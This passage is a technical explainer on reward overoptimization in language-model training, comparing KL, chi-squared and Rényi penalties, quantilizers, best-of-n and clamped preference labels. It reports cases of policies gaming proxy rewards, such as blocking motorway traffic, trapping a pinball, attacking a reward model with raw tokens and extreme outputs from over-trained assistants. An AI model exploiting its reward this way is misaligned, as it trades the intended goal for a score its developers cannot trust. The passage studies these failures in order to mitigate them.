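with the covariance taken over the reference model's answers. It is 0.145 here, so weakening the penalty raises true reward at first. Under a KL penalty, the covariance that matters is between true reward and exp(r/β), which gives far more weight to the exploit. If the exploit's proxy reward were 50, the ordinary covariance would be negative too, and any chi-squared-penalized training would lower true reward. But the damage would be smaller. At β = 5, the policy would give the exploit 11% of the time, where the KL-penalized one gives it 99.5% of the time.

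### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this kind of relationship to define reward hacking. They count a reward as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. A run whose true reward rises and then falls, but stays above the reference policy's level, would count as overoptimization in the earlier sections but not as reward hacking under this definition.

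The definition, unlike the angle used by Karwowski and colleagues, weights errors by how often they occur under the reference policy. In the three-answer example, the correlation is 0.47 even though the angle is 139°.

Let c be the correlation, and let Δ stand for a policy's gain over the reference policy. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation under the reference policy puts both on the same scale. The proxy minus c times the true reward then has a variance of 1 − c², and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to that difference gives

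Δtrue/σ_true ≥ (1/c) · [ Δproxy/σ_proxy − √((1 − c²) · χ²) ].

If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has risen. The bound can be quite tight. For the KL-penalized policy at β = 5 in the original example, it guarantees a gain of at least 0.017, and the actual gain is 0.022. At β = 2, it allows a loss of up to 0.006, and the actual loss is 0.006.

Using the formula requires an estimate of c, which is difficult to get when exploits are rare. If a developer's sample of reference answers contained no exploits, c would appear to be 1, and the formula would set the regularization to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some decision problems the right-hand side never rises above zero, even though a policy exists that improves both rewards. In those cases the bound prevents reward hacking but also rules out a safe improvement.

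### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested four simulated tasks and a language model. In the traffic task, the proxy rewards a few automated cars for the average speed of all traffic, but the designers want short journeys. The unregularized policy blocked the motorway's entrances, so traffic already on it sped up while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. In the pandemic task, the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns. In the glucose task, it puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In the tomato grid, it rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant appears watered. For the language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

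They penalized either the difference between the two policies' actions in each state, as is usual for language models, or the difference between their occupancy measures. Calculating the second directly is infeasible in a large environment, so they trained another network to tell apart the states and actions that the two policies reach, and used its output to estimate the density ratio. The table gives the median true reward of five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

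| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, untrained | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |

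Every penalty prevented most of the damage. In the glucose task, penalizing differences in occupancy instead of actions mattered far more than replacing KL with chi-squared. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. In the tomato grid, only the combination of chi-squared and occupancy brought a large gain. KL did better than chi-squared in the traffic and pandemic tasks when the penalty covered only the states a policy reached, not its actions.

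The table shows results for the best of several penalty coefficients, and Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward to identify it. A developer without the true reward would benefit more from their finding that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of coefficients.

They also proved that no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee like theirs. The proof covers every f-divergence, a family that includes KL and chi-squared and is analysed in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026). An f-divergence averages a convex function of the density ratio over the reference policy. For any f-divergence and any correlation below 1, there is a decision problem in which a policy improves the penalized objective but lowers the true reward.

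When a language model writes one response to one prompt, the whole response counts as a single action, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. They would differ for an agent that uses tools or talks over many turns. On the language model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the variation between the KL runs.

### Chi-squared penalties on language models

Lambert observes that regularizers other than KL often appear in the literature and are gone by the next generation of the same models. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes one that requires changing a single line of DPO. DPO takes β times the log of the density ratio as the reward. The proposed method, chi-squared preference optimization, adds the ratio itself to the log before multiplying by β. Making a response a thousand times as probable therefore implies a reward of about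 1,007β, instead of 6.9β under DPO, and the preference data have to support that much larger reward.

The added term corresponds to a chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm to a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues keep the logarithm because a chi-squared penalty alone can set probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward could then no longer be recovered from the policy. If rewards span a range of R, the optimal policy under both penalties can make a response at most 1 + R/β times as probable as it is under the reference model, up to a constant factor. With KL alone, the limit is about exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 21 with both penalties and 485 million with KL alone.

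The method's guarantee again comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Let ε be the typical size of the reward model's error on the reference model's responses. A policy at chi-squared divergence χ² from the reference model can gain about ε√χ² from these errors, but the penalty subtracts β · χ². The difference is at most ε²/(4β), however far the policy moves. So the policy can be almost as good as any alternative that the data cover well, and the number of comparisons required depends on how well they cover that alternative. DPO, by contrast, can require data that cover every policy it might choose. The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded, that people's choices follow a standard formula based on that reward, and that the model can represent the optimal policy. The best β depends on quantities that the developer does not know.

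In one of the paper's examples, the reference model gives a safe answer, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. Two other answers have true rewards of 1 and 0. Each has a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, so the data may well include neither, and the reward model may confuse them. If it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO gives the worthless answer 96% of the time, while chi-squared preference optimization gives it about 0.5% of the time.

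Huang and colleagues tested both methods by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates at the end of training.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared preference optimization | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
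| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the standard settings in the first row, the difference between the two methods is within the margin of error. The new method does much better with a weak penalty or long training, though its win rate also fell after four passes at β = 0.05. At the same β, its policies stayed considerably closer to the reference model in KL, so a DPO run with a stronger penalty or an earlier stop might have matched it.

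A more recent test made the rewards heavy-tailed on purpose. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

D_α(π, ρ) = log( E_ρ[(π(y)/ρ(y))^α] ) / (α − 1).

Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + χ²). As the order approaches 1, Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence, and as the order grows, it approaches the log of the largest density ratio, which a quantilizer caps. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain in proxy reward for a class of heavy tails that includes exp(−√t). The class does not include t⁻³, but the Cauchy–Schwarz bound covers that case at order 2.

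They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, using a small reward model as the proxy and a stronger one to provide the gold score. Like Kwa and colleagues, they regard ordinary reward models as roughly light-tailed, so they made the tails heavier by raising the proxy scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. At the 8th power, a score of 1 stays the same and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. With a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference model, whereas with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 it rose and levelled off.

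In a second experiment, the extreme scores arose on their own. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model by feeding it raw tokens, which can earn high scores for nonsense. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored the decoded text. Its score rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

These experiments have two weaknesses as evidence for Rényi penalties. First, all the runs used β = 1, and for any given policy a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is at least as large as the KL divergence. The Rényi penalty was therefore stronger, and a larger β might have helped the KL runs as well. Second, the theorem assumes a fixed limit on the divergence, while the experiments subtract a penalty from the reward. A policy that always gives responses with rewards above t has a divergence of log(1/F(t))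 at every order. For the tail exp(−√t), that is only √t, while the reward is more than t. With unbounded heavy-tailed rewards, the penalized objective still has no maximum, because the logarithm in Rényi divergence makes the penalty too small to offset the rewards of the most extreme policies. A penalty on χ² itself does not have this problem, since χ² for the same policy is about exp(√t).

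## Quantilizers and the bound on rare disasters

A quantilizer rules out large density ratios, which a chi-squared penalty only discourages. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a 2016 paper as an alternative to agents that maximize a flawed objective. She was more concerned with rare disasters than with gradual overoptimization. The paper's abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and causes a crash because its objective doesn't penalize crashes.

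### The algorithm and its guarantee

Given a proxy reward, a reference model ρ and a fraction q, a quantilizer does the following:

1. Rank all responses by proxy reward.
2. Go down the ranking from the top, adding up reference probabilities, until they total q.
3. Sample from the responses covered so far, in proportion to their reference probabilities.

A response that straddles the boundary contributes only the part of its probability needed to reach q. Under π, each response above the boundary has probability ρ(y)/q, the one at the boundary has at most ρ(y)/q, and the rest have zero. So π(y) ≤ ρ(y)/q for every response.

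Now let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, such as the money that other people lose in a crash. Then

E_π[c] = Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ Σ (ρ(y)/q) · c(y) = E_ρ[c] / q.

With q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most 10 times its value under the reference model, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. Setting the cost c to 1 for disastrous responses and 0 for all others gives the same bound on the probability of a disaster. The bound holds even if the developer doesn't know what the cost is, and however the cost depends on the proxy reward. It also holds for a more capable optimizer, which only ranks the responses more accurately, so it prevents a large rise in expected cost instead of delaying it.

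The cap also limits average reward for some heavy tails where a limit on chi-squared divergence does not. With the tail t⁻¹·⁵, a model with a chi-squared divergence of 1 from the reference model can have an arbitrarily high average reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has the same divergence, but its average reward is only 4.8, compared with 3.0 for the reference model.

### The best guarantee when the cost is unknown

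Suppose a developer wants this guarantee for every non-negative cost. If the cost is zero for every response except y, the guarantee reduces to π(y) ≤ ρ(y)/q. Since y could be any response, an acceptable policy must obey this cap for all of them. The quantilizer is the policy with the highest average proxy reward among those that obey the cap. It gives the top-ranked response as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

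The guarantee also suggests choosing the q that maximizes the lower bound on the quantilizer's average true reward. If the true reward is the proxy reward minus the cost, and the average cost under the reference model is k, this bound is the quantilizer's average proxy reward minus k/q. In the three-answer example, only the exploit has a cost. That cost is 6 and the exploit's reference probability is 1%, so k = 0.06. The bound is highest at q = 0.30, where it is 1.13 − 0.20 = 0.93. This equals the average true reward, because all the cost falls inside the top fraction.

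But k depends on rare events, so it is easy to underestimate. A developer who tested 50 of the reference model's answers would see no exploit 61% of the time. If they then estimated k as 0, the same calculation would give q = 0.01 or less, and the quantilizer would always choose the exploit.

The quantilizer is the best choice only when the cost function is the worst possible one. A developer with reason to distrust the highest scores could do better by discarding those answers too. In the example, skipping the top 1% of answers and sampling from the next 29% gives the good answer every time.

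### A rare event under a KL limit

Every response a quantilizer can give, except any at the boundary, is 1/q times as likely as under the reference model, so the quantilizer's KL divergence from that model is log(1/q). With q = e⁻¹⁰, the divergence is 10 nats. No response becomes more than e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely, so an event with a reference probability of one in a million has a probability of at most 2.2% under the quantilizer.

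A KL limit of 10 nats allows far more. Let f be the event's reference probability and p its probability under the policy. Changing the proportions of responses inside or outside the event only adds to the KL divergence, so the cheapest way to reach p keeps the old proportions, as the heavy-tailed policies in the previous section did. It costs

KL = p · log(p/f) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

For f = 10⁻⁶ and p = 0.763, the first term is 10.3 and the second is −0.3, which add up to the limit of 10 nats. A policy restricted only by that limit can therefore make the event happen about 76% of the time. The difference widens as the event becomes rarer.

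| Reference probability of the event | Highest probability with q = e⁻¹⁰ | Highest probability within 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| One in a million | 2.2% | 76% |
| One in a billion | 0.0022% | 52% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0000022% | 39% |

The figures in the last column are worst cases, which a policy would approach only if the proxy reward favoured the event strongly enough. The optimum under a KL penalty also has a cap, the same e¹⁰ for a pass-or-fail reward and β = 0.1. But this cap holds only at the exact optimum, so it does not cover a policy that has only partly converged or one that training holds at a KL target.

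The quantilizer's cap lowers its average proxy reward somewhat. If proxy rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at 10 nats averages 4.47, while the quantilizer averages 4.14.

### Best-of-n has a cap too

Best-of-n can return a response y only if y appears at least once among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n · ρ(y), where ρ(y) is the probability of y under the reference model. So best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as the reference model does, which is the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n. Beirami and colleagues show that when rewards have no ties, the exact probability is F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ, where F(y) is the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the share that score lower. For a rare response at the top of the ranking, this is close to n · ρ(y). The bounds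 on Rényi divergence in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lead to the same cap, since they approach log n as the order grows.

Unlike a quantilizer, best-of-n returns a response below the top 1/n about 37% of the time, when none of its n draws is in that range. Beirami and colleagues proved that best-of-n beats a random reference response on proxy reward at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 91% for n = 10. A quantilizer with the same cap does so 95% of the time.

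Despite its cap, best-of-n overoptimized in OpenAI's experiment. The three-answer example shows how both can be true.

| n | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Cap on the exploit | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.058 | 0.865 | 0.077 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| 70 | 0.000 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.70 | −0.01 |
| 300 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.951 | 1.00 | −0.90 |

The exploit stays under its cap in every row, but at 1% it is too common for a cap of 70 to help. A disaster with a reference probability of one in a million would have a probability below 0.03% at n = 300. So the cap limits rare harm but does not stop common errors from lowering the true reward.

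*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a difficult case in which best-of-n falls short of a better policy by at least 0.17 · ε · √n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the reference model's responses. With ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the shortfall is at least 0.53. The loss can't grow at a faster rate in n, because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as the reference model does. This keeps chi-squared divergence below n, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound then limits the effect of the errors to ε√n.

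Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for this turning point using responses that have both proxy and true scores, so it needs information that developers usually lack.

Khalaf and colleagues also use HedgeTune to tune soft best-of-n, which chooses among the n draws at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λr). A low λ spreads the choice over several good candidates, so a single overrated one is not automatically chosen. The cap of n still holds, as it does for any rule that picks from n draws. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots. Without selection, these models completed 43.8% of tasks safely.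 With 75 candidates, the better settings of soft selection raised this by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes lowering the scores of responses that are unlike the reference model's typical ones before choosing the best.

### What the guarantee assumes

The bound is useful only if disasters are rare under the reference model. If the reference model causes a disaster in one of every thousand responses, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may cause one every time. To be 95% sure that something happens less than once in a million responses, a developer needs about three million responses in which it never happens, and someone has to recognize it if it does. If the reference model doesn't accurately predict what people would do, the cap is a multiple of the model's disaster rate, not the human rate. The expected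 number of disasters also grows with the number of responses. Over a million responses, a reference model with a one-in-a-million disaster rate causes one disaster on average, while a quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰ could cause up to about 22,000.

The cost must also have a lower bound. The proof assumes the cost is non-negative, so the proxy reward can overstate a response's value but not understate it. Suppose instead that nine in ten of the reference model's responses have a hidden benefit of 10, and the tenth has a hidden cost of 90. The average cost is zero, so the reference model looks harmless. If the costly response also has the highest proxy reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always chooses it and loses 90. Taylor recognized this weakness and, according to MIRI, showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

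Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where the caps on each choice multiply. Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a row, each between two equally likely options, and quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.5. It then always takes the option with the higher proxy reward. The reference model would produce that sequence about once in a million attempts (1 in 2²⁰), while the agent produces it every time. If the harm from each choice depends on that choice alone, the expected total harm still at most doubles. It can grow far more if the harm depends on a combination of choices, such as 20 ordinary-looking edits to a program that together open a security hole.

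Quantilizing the whole sequence at once keeps the cap at 2, but the agent then has to rank complete plans. A language model would have to rank finished responses, because choosing each of 500 tokens separately with q = 0.5 would raise the cap to 2⁵⁰⁰.

### Carey's conditions and experiments

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when a quantilizer is the right choice. He writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part, and assumes the hidden part averages at least −k over human demonstrations, which serve as the reference distribution. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on how positive and how negative the hidden part can be.

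| Limits on the hidden part | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It cannot exceed c, but can be arbitrarily negative | Quantilizing |
| It cannot fall below −c, but can be arbitrarily positive | Maximizing the proxy reward, or imitating the demonstrations |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating the demonstrations |

In the first case, hidden benefits of up to c lower the quantilizer's guarantee by c(1 − q)/q, which is the 90 in the example above. In the second, maximizing the proxy reward guarantees its highest available value minus c, while imitation guarantees its average over the demonstrations minus k, so the developer should choose the method with the larger guarantee. In the third, any departure from the demonstrations could be arbitrarily bad. This case seems the most realistic for an agent whose actions have large and unforeseen effects, which is the kind Taylor had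 in mind.

Carey then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxy rewards. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line on a hill, but the proxy reward is how far right it is at each moment. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should move forward without falling, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely.

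People supplied 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. Carey ranked them by proxy reward, kept the top fraction, and trained a network to imitate it. He used fractions of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five runs of each. He compared the resulting networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with agents trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy reward.

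The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks and earned little true reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat these agents in every task, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than plain imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task in which the theory gave them a guarantee. The paper's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is more favourable than the results.

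A lack of data may partly explain this. The top 1% of the pinball demonstrations is about four games, compared with 38 demonstrations for Hopper. The networks also only approximated the quantilizer, so its cap did not strictly apply to them.

### Is a quantilized language model any safer?

A language model trained on human writing is an obvious reference distribution, and a developer can roughly quantilize it by drawing 1/q responses and keeping the best. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, argues that this adds little. With q near 1, the system is about as safe as the people it imitates and no more capable. As q shrinks, it becomes more capable by producing responses that are less and less likely under the model. Some of these might imitate an exceptional biologist on their best day, but others might imitate a deceptive AI pretending to be one. The search also takes a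 lot of computation, since q = e⁻¹⁰ requires about 22,000 samples per response and halving q doubles that number.

One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that optimize without a generative model, in cases where the training data are safe and the task needs only light filtering. They were never meant to make generative models safer. The same commenter thinks unsafe training data are the more likely failure, and suggests that training a second model on the filtered responses could avoid the compute needed for sampling. Another commenter proposes feeding the system's outputs back into its training data, so that its baseline for normal work improves over time. But each round would multiply the cap on how far the system can depart from the original model, much as reference resets remove the fixed limit on distance.

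A third commenter objects that the guarantee needs an upper limit on hidden cost, and Jermyn doubts that any useful limit exists. The theorem needs only a lower limit and a finite average cost under the reference model. The objection still matters in practice because, without an upper limit, no number of harmless samples can show that the average cost is small.

Jermyn is right that capability and risk both rise as q falls, but they need not rise by the same amount. Suppose the reference model gives an excellent answer once in 1,000 responses and a disastrous one once in a billion. If only the disastrous answers rank above the excellent ones, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 gives an excellent answer almost every time and a disastrous one at most once in a million. If disastrous answers are as common as excellent ones and rank above them, no choice of q makes an excellent answer more likely than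 a disastrous one.

### A cap that developers can calibrate

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as a theoretical tool more than a practical design. A method from 2026 comes close to putting its cap into practice. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy and an optimized one, which developers can train in any way they like. They cut the optimized policy's probability for each response to at most C times the safe policy's, then renormalize:

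π(y) ∝ min( π_opt(y), C · ρ(y) ).

In the three-answer example, the KL-penalized policy at β = 1 gives the exploit 49.9% of the time and has a true reward of −0.23. Capping the policy's density ratio at C = 2 reduces the exploit's weight to 0.02 and leaves the other two answers' weights unchanged. The weights now sum to 0.52, so after renormalizing, the exploit has a probability of 3.8% and the true reward is 0.47. Renormalizing also raises the exploit's density ratio from 2 to 3.8, which is above the cap.

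To sample from this policy, the program draws a response y from the optimized policy and keeps it with probability min(1, C · ρ(y)/π_opt(y)). Otherwise it draws again. Here it keeps 52% of draws, so a response takes about two attempts. This largely answers Jermyn's objection about compute, because the search already happened when the policy was optimized.

To choose C, Prinster and colleagues use responses from the safe policy, each labelled by whether it broke a given rule. They weight each response by its density ratio to estimate how often the capped policy would break the rule, and they count the next, unseen response as a violation. They raise C from a low value and stop before the estimate passes the user's tolerance. They proved that the average violation rate then stays within the tolerance plus a term for how much the chosen C would change if one observation were replaced.

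In a small test on a language model, a Pythia model with 14 million parameters wrote sequences of 32 symbols, an artificial version of protein design in which some sequences are infeasible. Without the cap, the share of infeasible samples rose above 80% over repeated rounds of DPO. The cap limited that share, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better sequences than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

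Those tolerances are far above the rates that matter for rare disasters. With 1,000 labelled responses, the allowance for the unseen one is about 0.1%, so the method cannot certify a lower rate. Certifying a rate of one in a million would take at least a million labels. The method also calibrates C for only one kind of violation, which the developer must be able to name and check. As with a quantilizer, the only protection against harms that nobody thought to label is the cap on the density ratio.

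## Clamped preference probabilities in Constitutional AI

Clamping acts on the labels that the reward model learns from, whereas KL penalties and quantilizers act later, on the policy. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used clamping in *Constitutional AI*, where they aimed to train a harmless assistant using a model's judgments of harm instead of human labels. People still judged which responses were more helpful.

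Constitutional AI used 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and the model to be fine-tuned generated two responses to each. A feedback model received the conversation, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, such as a request to choose the less harmful response. The labels were the feedback model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" as the next piece of text, rescaled to add up to 1. For example, raw probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 became a label of 0.75 in favour of A. A reward model was trained on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning then optimized the policy against it.

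These soft labels worked much better than hard labels, which are always 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated, meaning the feedback model was right about 70% of the time when it gave an option a probability of 0.7.

### Labels after written reasoning

The researchers also tried asking the feedback model to reason step by step before it chose, which made larger models noticeably more accurate. But the model usually ended its reasoning by naming the better response. Once it had written that A was better, "(A)" was almost certain to come next, however close the comparison was. The labels were therefore nearly always close to 0 or 1 and no longer well calibrated. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports the same tendency in later model judges, and finds that leaving out the reasoning spread the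 scores more widely and often improved the judgments.

One remedy is to sample the reasoning several times and average the results. If seven attempts in ten favour A, the average label is about 0.7. This multiplies the compute needed for each label, so Bai and colleagues instead clamped the labels, setting any probability above 0.6 to 0.6 and any below 0.4 to 0.4.

Without the clamp, the policy learned to give more extreme responses. Clamping to 20–80% slightly improved the results, and clamping to 40–60% improved them further, so the main results use the narrower band. The paper compares the bands only qualitatively, without scores. Clamping was one of several changes that seemed to make responses better and more varied, along with new principles that discouraged overreaction. These changes were meant to address overoptimization, in which policies trained for too long became overly harsh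 towards people who sent harmful prompts, or told most of them "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### From a label to a reward gap

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), where g = r(A) − r(B).

For a label p, the training loss is −p · log P − (1 − p) · log(1 − P), and its slope with respect to g is P − p. Training therefore widens the gap until P equals p, which happens at g = log(p/(1 − p)). A label of 0.6 gives a gap of log 1.5, or 0.405. With a label of 1, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so the gap has no stopping point.

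The optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by exp(g/β), where g is the difference in their rewards. A preference label of p corresponds to a difference of log(p/(1 − p)), so the factor is (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

| Label | Reward gap | Change in odds, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.405 | 1.5 | 58 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
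| 0.8 | 1.39 | 4 | 1 million | 2 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 0.98 | 3.89 | 49 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶⁹ |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

Clamping shrinks the most one-sided preferences the most. Suppose the feedback model's reasoning favours one kind of response over another in a fraction f of many similar pairs. Hard labels average f, while clamped labels average 0.4 + 0.2f. At f = 0.6, clamping reduces the gap in log-odds between the two kinds of response from 0.41 to 0.08. At f = 0.9, it reduces the gap from 2.20 to 0.32, and at f = 1, from infinity to 0.41. Clamping doesn't change which kind of response ranks higher.

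Clamping can help more than strengthening the KL penalty. In the three-answer example, the proxy rewards are 0 for the ordinary answer, 1 for the good answer and 5 for the exploit. These correspond to labels of 0.73 for the good answer over the ordinary one, 0.98 for the exploit over the good answer and 0.99 for the exploit over the ordinary one. Clamping lowers all three labels to 0.6. A reward model trained equally on all three pairs then learns rewards of about 0, 0.27 and 0.54.

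| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | True reward | True reward without clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.347 | 0.016 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.354 | 0.570 | 0.076 | 0.49 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.595 | 0.310 | 0.28 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The best setting with clamping gives a true reward of 0.50, compared with 0.305 for the KL penalty alone. When the good answer's odds against the ordinary answer grow by some factor, clamping makes the exploit's odds grow by the square of that factor instead of its fifth power. But the judge still ranks the exploit first, so the exploit becomes the most likely answer once the penalty is weak enough.

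### The penalty in Anthropic's experiment

Penalties in real training are often weak. In OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human ratings were best with a penalty coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at 0 and 2. Even at 0.02, a preference label of 0.6 allows the odds to change by a factor of 600 million.

Bai and colleagues reused the training settings of an earlier Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its KL coefficient was 0.001, which the researchers thought "might actually be wholly unnecessary". With that coefficient, the clamp lets the odds between two responses change by a factor of 1.5¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁶. That limit is too loose to explain why clamping helped in Constitutional AI.

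Clamping may have helped by slowing training down. Replacing a label of 0.98 with 0.6 makes the reward gap almost ten times smaller, so the same change in odds would take roughly ten times as many steps. That would delay overoptimization without preventing it. Some algorithms would remove even the delay. For example, GRPO commonly divides each response's advantage over its group by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so shrinking every gap by the same factor would not slow training.

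Clamping may also have changed the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of Anthropic's earlier policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, which the researchers blamed on optimizing too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Constitutional AI clamped only the harmlessness labels. This probably reduced their influence on the reward relative to the human judgments of helpfulness, which would discourage extreme responses even without a KL penalty. Bai and colleagues did not test either explanation.

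### Responses that the judge never compared

The limit in the first table applies only where the reward model reproduces the label exactly, even with a strong KL penalty. The Bradley–Terry formula gives each response a single reward, so the gaps between successive responses add up. Suppose the judge compares A with B, B with C, and so on through eleven responses, and every label is 0.6. The reward gap between the first and last responses is then 4.05. At β = 0.1, the odds between them can change by a factor of 4 × 10¹⁷, the same factor that β = 0.01 allows for a single pair labeled 0.6.

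Comparing the first response directly with the last would only partly restore the limit. In the three-answer example, the judge compared the exploit with the ordinary answer and the label was 0.6, yet the learned gap was 0.54 instead of 0.405 because the reward model could not fit all three labels at once. At β = 0.1, this raises the largest change in odds from a factor of 58 to about 230. If the judge compares every pair in a ranking, the gap between the top and the bottom levels off at about 0.8 as the ranking gets longer.

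Anthropic's harmlessness data contained only one comparison for each prompt, so the reward model had to extrapolate from other conversations to score any other response the policy might write. If it learned from clamped labels that one comforting phrase adds 0.405 to the score, and it simply added up such phrases, a response with five of them would score 2.03 above a response with none. At β = 0.1, its odds could then grow by a factor of 600 million, even if no label in the training data were above 0.6.

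### What happens when preferences are certain

A label of 1 implies an infinite reward gap, which no KL penalty can offset. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. For a pair of responses with label p, DPO's loss is lowest when the odds between them have changed by the factor in the first table, (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). If p is 1, the loss keeps falling until the rejected response has a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. Raising β to keep the policy close to the reference model only slows this down.

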